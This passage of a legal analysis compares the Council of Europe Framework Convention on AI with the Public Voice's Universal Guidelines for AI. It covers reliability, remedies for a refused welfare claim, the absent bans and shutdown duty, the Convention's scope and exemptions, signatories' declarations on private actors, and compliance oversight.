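The Guidelines have separate obligations for accuracy, data quality, public safety and cybersecurity. The Convention covers most of this in Article 12, a single sentence that requires Parties to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security, so a Party could choose others.

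Stoyanova reads Article 12 as an obligation to ensure adequate quality and security, and argues that setting technical standards is not enough to meet it. Her reading would make the article more useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "could".

Earlier wording was firmer. The Council of Europe draft of January 2023 would have required states to ensure adequate requirements for safety, data quality, cybersecurity and robustness, among other things. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the December 2023 draft still listed accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity as options, but none of these terms appears in the final article. The explanatory report lists them as aspects of reliability that measures should address. It also mentions recording where data came from in its discussion of transparency.

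The Guidelines' public safety obligation requires institutions to assess and control the risks of AI systems that direct physical devices, such as vehicles. Article 16 of the Convention could cover a dangerous vehicle because a fatal accident may affect the right to life. A Party would then have to treat the danger as a human rights risk, but it would have no specific duty to require safety controls on the device.

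### Example: an AI system refuses a welfare benefit

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide welfare claims, and the system refuses a woman's claim. The Convention is in force and her country is a Party to it.

She may first need to find out that the agency used AI. Under the Guidelines, the public should already know which institution is responsible for the system. Under the Convention, she should normally receive a notice if she applied through a chatbot. If she filled in a form and received a letter, she may not have "interacted" with the system, so Article 15(2) may not cover her. Stoyanova notes that Article 14 also imposes no clear duty to tell people that a system was used.

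Next, she wants to know why the agency refused her claim. The Guidelines entitle her to the factors and logic behind the decision, for example that the system counted a former partner's income as hers. Under Article 14, her state must make sure she has enough information to contest the refusal if the system can significantly affect human rights and at least substantially informed the decision. She would have a good argument that the system meets the first condition, because the Council of Europe lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI whose adverse impacts could become human rights violations. Her state would still have some discretion over both conditions.

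If a claimant asks for an official to decide her claim, the Guidelines support her request. Under the narrower reading in their explanatory memorandum, she could at least have a person assess the outcome if the system had failed. The Convention entitles her to effective procedural safeguards, but whether these include review by an official would probably depend on her country's law.

She may also suspect that the agency used incorrect data. The Guidelines require the agency to ensure the accuracy of its decision and the quality of its data, but Article 12 of the Convention gives her no comparable claim. Article 11 could help her more, because it requires states to protect personal data, including through existing law, and data protection laws often let people correct errors.

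The Convention helps the woman more than the Guidelines do if the agency refuses to cooperate. The Guidelines make the agency responsible for the decision but give her nowhere to complain. Under Article 14 of the Convention, she must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. If the refusal violated her human rights, she must also have access to an effective remedy, to the extent that her country's international obligations require one. An ordinary mistake might not violate her human rights, and she would then have to rely on the country's usual benefit appeals.

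The lack of detail about welfare was a deliberate choice at the CAHAI stage. The Council of Europe paper recommended that the treaty contain only general rules for public administration and leave areas such as social benefits to separate instruments.

### What the Convention adds

The remedies in Article 14 are the most important addition. Most extend existing human rights procedures to AI, but the documentation requirement could make those procedures easier to use. An authorised body could examine system records that an individual would not know to ask for. According to the explanatory report, public interest organisations may also be able to complain in some situations, if national law allows it.

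Article 5 protects democratic processes, which the Guidelines do not mention. States must take measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report mentions disinformation and foreign interference in elections among the risks. Article 5 is cautiously worded, but the Guidelines would not cover most of these harms because they are mainly about decisions that affect individuals.

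Article 8's transparency requirements include identifying AI-generated content. Stoyanova traces this addition to the December 2023 draft, when image and text generators were in wide use. The explanatory report suggests labels and watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in the output), if they are available and have proven effective. The Guidelines date from 2018 and have no equivalent requirement.

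Article 18 requires states to take "due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and people with disabilities. The Guidelines give everyone the same rights and do not single out either group. The explanatory report connects this duty to the UN conventions on children's and disability rights, and to the risk that people will use AI to facilitate the sexual exploitation and abuse of children. A Party that has not ratified those UN conventions must still consider these needs under its own law.

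## Does the Convention contain the Guidelines' bans and shutdown duty, and whom does it bind?

The Convention contains neither of the Guidelines' two bans nor their duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control. It does not prohibit any use of AI outright, but Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or another measure for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

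The Convention is not yet in force and binds nobody, but once in force it will bind states and the EU rather than companies. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). A few days earlier, the Dutch register had listed only the EU as having ratified. The Council of Europe listed no further ratification up to 9 November, so the treaty then needed three more to enter into force, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states.

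### Secret profiling

The Guidelines forbid any institution to set up or keep a secret profiling system. The Public Voice derived this ban from the duty to identify the institution behind an AI system, because outsiders cannot hold an institution accountable for a profile they don't know about.

Article 11 of the Convention comes closest to the Guidelines' ban on secret profiling. It requires measures to protect privacy and personal data but, according to the explanatory report, no particular form of regulation. The commentary on Article 8 is more useful because it describes transparency as including telling people how a system processes information and how far it automates important decisions. Applied strictly, this would expose many secret profiles. But Parties may weigh disclosure against trade secrets, national security and other interests, so some profiles could stay secret.

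The preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". As a statement of purpose, it can guide how a court reads the articles, but it does not create a ban.

### Unitary scoring

The Public Voice's ban on unitary scoring grew out of an older concern in data protection law. Many countries restrict universal identifiers, such as a single number that links a person's tax, health and police records, because they make it easy to build a complete profile. The Public Voice thought a universal score was worse, because it also determines in advance how a person will fare in unrelated parts of life. For example, a low score caused by unpaid fines might hurt someone's applications for housing, a loan and a university place.

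The Convention does not mention scoring. The commentary on Article 7 comes closest, warning that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points". A general citizen score arguably does that. But Article 7 only requires measures "to respect" human dignity and individual autonomy, and a government could argue that it respects both while scoring its citizens.

### How the proposed bans became a duty to assess

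CAHAI's proposal on bans was itself cautious. In its December 2021 paper, published by the Council of Europe, it proposed that the treaty provide for the "possibility" of a full or partial ban or moratorium on AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk. It also suggested that negotiators consider the same for research on some of these systems.

CAHAI named two kinds of system that might need particular attention:

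- systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance
- social scoring that determines access to essential services.

It also limited bans to cases where there was an objective finding of unacceptable risk and no other feasible measure would work equally well. Governments should be able to reverse a ban if the risk fell.

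The zero draft of June 2022 went further and included bans on specific uses, including social scoring, which CAHAI had given as an example. Several governments questioned these bans. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, a commentary on the early 2023 draft, describes a clause that left bans to each country's competent authority.

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) would have required each Party to "put in place mechanisms" for a ban, a moratorium or other appropriate measures. A government might have met this by giving a regulator the power to suspend a system. The final text requires each Party only to "assess the need" for such measures. However, the July wording was a proposal by CAI's chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so the change does not show that governments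 agreed to a stronger duty and then abandoned it.

Under the final text, each Party decides whether a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and then whether to ban it or take another measure. If a government sees no such conflict in its own scoring system, Article 16(4) does not require it to consider either step. The explanatory report kept most of CAHAI's conditions for imposing a ban, including looking for milder measures and allowing the ban to be reversed, but not its examples of what to ban.

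Article 4 partly makes up for this. It requires each Party to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations, which the explanatory report treats as obligations to achieve a result. If a use of AI always violates human rights, the state has to stop it, whatever the state concludes under Article 16(4). But someone would first have to establish the violation, whereas the Guidelines' bans apply without proof of harm.

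### Could the Convention imply a duty to shut a system down?

The Public Voice called termination "the ultimate statement of accountability". It reasoned that AI systems must remain under human control, so an institution that can no longer control a system must terminate it.

CAHAI did not propose this duty. It asked for the "necessary level of human oversight" throughout a system's lifecycle, and the July 2023 draft had no shutdown clause either. By contrast, earlier drafts included a right to human review, which the negotiators removed.

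One could argue that three articles together create a shutdown duty. Article 8 requires oversight. Article 12 concerns reliability, and under its commentary, systems should be "secure and safe by design". Article 16 requires Parties to have measures to prevent and mitigate risks, keep monitoring them, and seek an adequate response to harm. If a system is violating people's rights and nobody can correct it, turning it off may be the only adequate response.

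The explanatory report gives this argument some support. It counts retirement as part of a system's lifecycle and notes that the decision to retire a system can come at any time during operation. Its commentary on Article 15 also recommends that, where appropriate, systems have built-in limits they cannot override and respond to their human operators.

The argument is reasonable for severe cases, but it does not show that the Convention contains the Guidelines' duty. The commentary on Article 15 discusses keeping control but not what to do once control is lost. Article 16 applies only when there is a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, while the termination Guideline applies whenever control is lost.

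For example, a city might use an AI system to allocate school places and find that its staff can no longer change or override it, although the allocations still seem fair. The Guidelines would require the city to shut the system down. The Convention would require the state to have measures to deal with the risks, but the city could probably keep using the system while trying to fix it.

### Whom and what does the Convention cover?

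Article 3 sets out the scope.

| Actor or activity | How the Convention applies |
|---|---|
| Public authorities at every level | In full |
| Private actors working on their behalf | In full |
| Other private actors | The Party must address the risks, but chooses how |
| National security | The Party need not apply the Convention, but must respect international law and its own democratic institutions |
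| National defence | Outside the Convention |
| Research and development before release | Outside the Convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

A government cannot avoid the Convention by hiring a contractor. The explanatory report includes firms that provide public services under contract, and Stoyanova compares this to the general rules on when a state is responsible for the conduct of others. If a ministry delegates benefit decisions to a company that uses AI, the ministry remains responsible.

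For other private actors, each Party must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which include transparency, privacy, remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, voluntary measures can count as appropriate. A Party may change its declaration at any time.

CAHAI wanted the same treaty rules to apply "irrespective of whether" an actor was public or private. The early drafts followed this advice, using the terms "AI provider" and "AI user" to regulate companies directly. Stoyanova found that the July 2023 draft removed these terms. That draft still had a single scope for all AI activities, and the choice between two routes came later.

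The national security exemption depends on what a system is used for. The Convention applies when the police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but a Party need not apply it when an intelligence service uses the same product to find a foreign spy, even if a private company operates the system. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary law enforcement as long as national security is not at stake. But the treaty does not define national security, so a Party has some room to interpret the exemption broadly.

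The Convention was never likely to cover defence, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it. CAHAI accepted this in 2021 but left national security open for negotiation.

The research exemption is limited. According to the explanatory report, once a developer releases a system, the system should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how the developer designed it. But if a developer loses control of an unreleased model, the Convention applies only if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

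Federal states may also reserve the right to apply the Convention in line with their constitutional division of powers, provided that it applies to the central government. This could matter if a country such as the United States ratified, since state and local authorities account for much public use of AI. The Convention allows no other reservations.

### What have signatories declared about private companies?

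Three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration on private actors by late October 2026, according to the Dutch register at Overheid.nl.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI to private actors |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through its AI Act |

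The others can wait until they ratify. Bosnia and Herzegovina has since done so, which means that its declaration was due on 28 October.

Norway's declaration is the simplest commitment. The EU makes the same choice but relies on the AI Act, adding that other EU legislation may also contribute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) already included a declaration on private actors in July 2025. A year later, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

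If the Convention took effect in the spring of 2027, the EU would therefore have to address risks from private companies before some of the main rules it relies on had started to apply. In the meantime, it could point to data protection and discrimination law, but this would be a partial answer because those laws were not written to provide the risk management that Article 16 requires.

Article 27 also requires EU countries that become Parties to apply EU rules among themselves where those rules cover the same subject. Unlike the July 2023 draft, the final text adds that this must not undermine the treaty's object and purpose, or its full application between EU countries and other Parties. This is one of the few points on which the final wording is firmer than the draft.

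### Example: a government scores its citizens

Suppose a government outside the EU scores every resident using tax records, fines and social media posts, and officials consult the score when they allocate housing and university places. The Guidelines prohibit the government from even creating such a score.

The Convention would apply in full because a public authority produces the score. The government would have to assess the risks, protect personal data, respect equality and provide remedies for human rights violations. If it concluded that the score was compatible with human rights, Article 16(4) would not require it to consider a ban. A resident could still challenge the score in court under existing human rights law, and would have a strong case if the score led to discrimination.

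The score also might not use AI as the Convention defines it. Article 2 covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the explanatory report distinguishes these from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A score that deducts ten points for each unpaid fine might therefore fall outside the Convention. The Guidelines' ban would still apply to it, because the Public Voice understood AI more broadly, to include rule-based decisions.

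### Example: an employer keeps secret profiles

Suppose a private company uses AI to analyse its employees' emails and predict who will resign or join a union, but does not tell them. The Guidelines prohibit this profiling because it is secret.

If the country has made the same choice as Ukraine, the Convention does not require it to apply the articles on transparency, privacy and remedies to the company. The country must still address the risks in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment and retention among the uses that could lead to human rights violations, so a government could not easily justify ignoring them. But it might respond with guidance to employers or an industry code, and an employee who discovered the profile might have no new right to see it.

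In a country that had followed Norway, the state would need measures to protect the employee's privacy and, where appropriate, to give her enough information to contest a decision. She would be better off there, although the Convention would not ban the profiles there either. In both countries, data protection law might be her best option.

### Criticism of the final text, and the case for it

The Parliamentary Assembly and civil society groups object that the treaty treats public and private actors unequally. The objection is serious because companies develop and operate many of the systems that affect people's rights.

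The usual defense of this flexibility is that the negotiating countries regulate companies in very different ways. The explanatory report cites their differing legal systems and traditions, and says that Parties choosing "other appropriate measures" are expected to develop their approach over time. Every Party must still address private-sector risks and declare which route it has chosen. But the treaty sets no deadline for moving from voluntary measures to binding ones.

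Stoyanova's broader criticism, based on comparing the published drafts, is that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, notably by regulating private actors only indirectly. She also notes the view that the involvement of non-member states such as the United States weakened the safeguards. This view is hard to test because the states' negotiating positions are confidential.

CAHAI recommended a treaty that countries outside Europe could join, because AI developers work across borders and shared rules would put them on a more equal footing. It pointed to the Budapest Convention and Convention 108, which then had 66 and 55 Parties. CAHAI's earlier feasibility study had given three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation could hold back innovation.

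None of the five signatory states outside the Council of Europe has ratified the Convention yet. If they never do, the Council of Europe will have gained little by accepting weaker rules.

Supporters can answer criticism of the exemptions by pointing to existing human rights law. An intelligence service that uses AI must still respect the right to privacy, and any interference with that right must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. Article 21 also preserves existing rights. This is a good answer to the fear that the exemptions make abuse lawful, but a less convincing defence of the treaty, because those protections would exist without it.

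Stoyanova does not regard the lack of detail as a fatal weakness, even though the Convention, unlike the AI Act, does not sort systems into risk categories. Her view seems right in principle, but the lack of detail leaves more to the bodies that monitor compliance.

### Who checks that a Party complies?

Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one domestic body that acts independently and has the powers and resources to oversee compliance. A Party can give this task to an existing data protection authority or human rights institution. The explanatory report also accepts oversight functions within government bodies that supervise AI, if those functions are separate enough from those they oversee. This arrangement may suit small countries, but it could make it harder for the public to trust a finding that the government has done nothing wrong.

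Each Party must also report on what it has done about public and private uses of AI. The first report is due within two years of becoming a Party, and further reports are due periodically. The July 2023 draft had no such requirement. Reporting could be particularly useful when a country chooses "other appropriate measures", because it would have to describe them to the other Parties.

The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of the Convention's Parties, which are the EU and the states that have joined. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings, recommend how to interpret the Convention and propose amendments. Its recommendations are not binding, although according to the explanatory report, Parties are expected to consider them in good faith. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when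 necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks.

The Conference cannot fine a Party or order it to stop using a system, and the Convention gives individuals no right to complain to the Conference. If two Parties disagree about what the Convention requires, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The July 2023 draft mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options, in brackets and only where the Parties concerned agreed, but the final article mentions neither. A Party can also leave the Convention with three to four months' notice.
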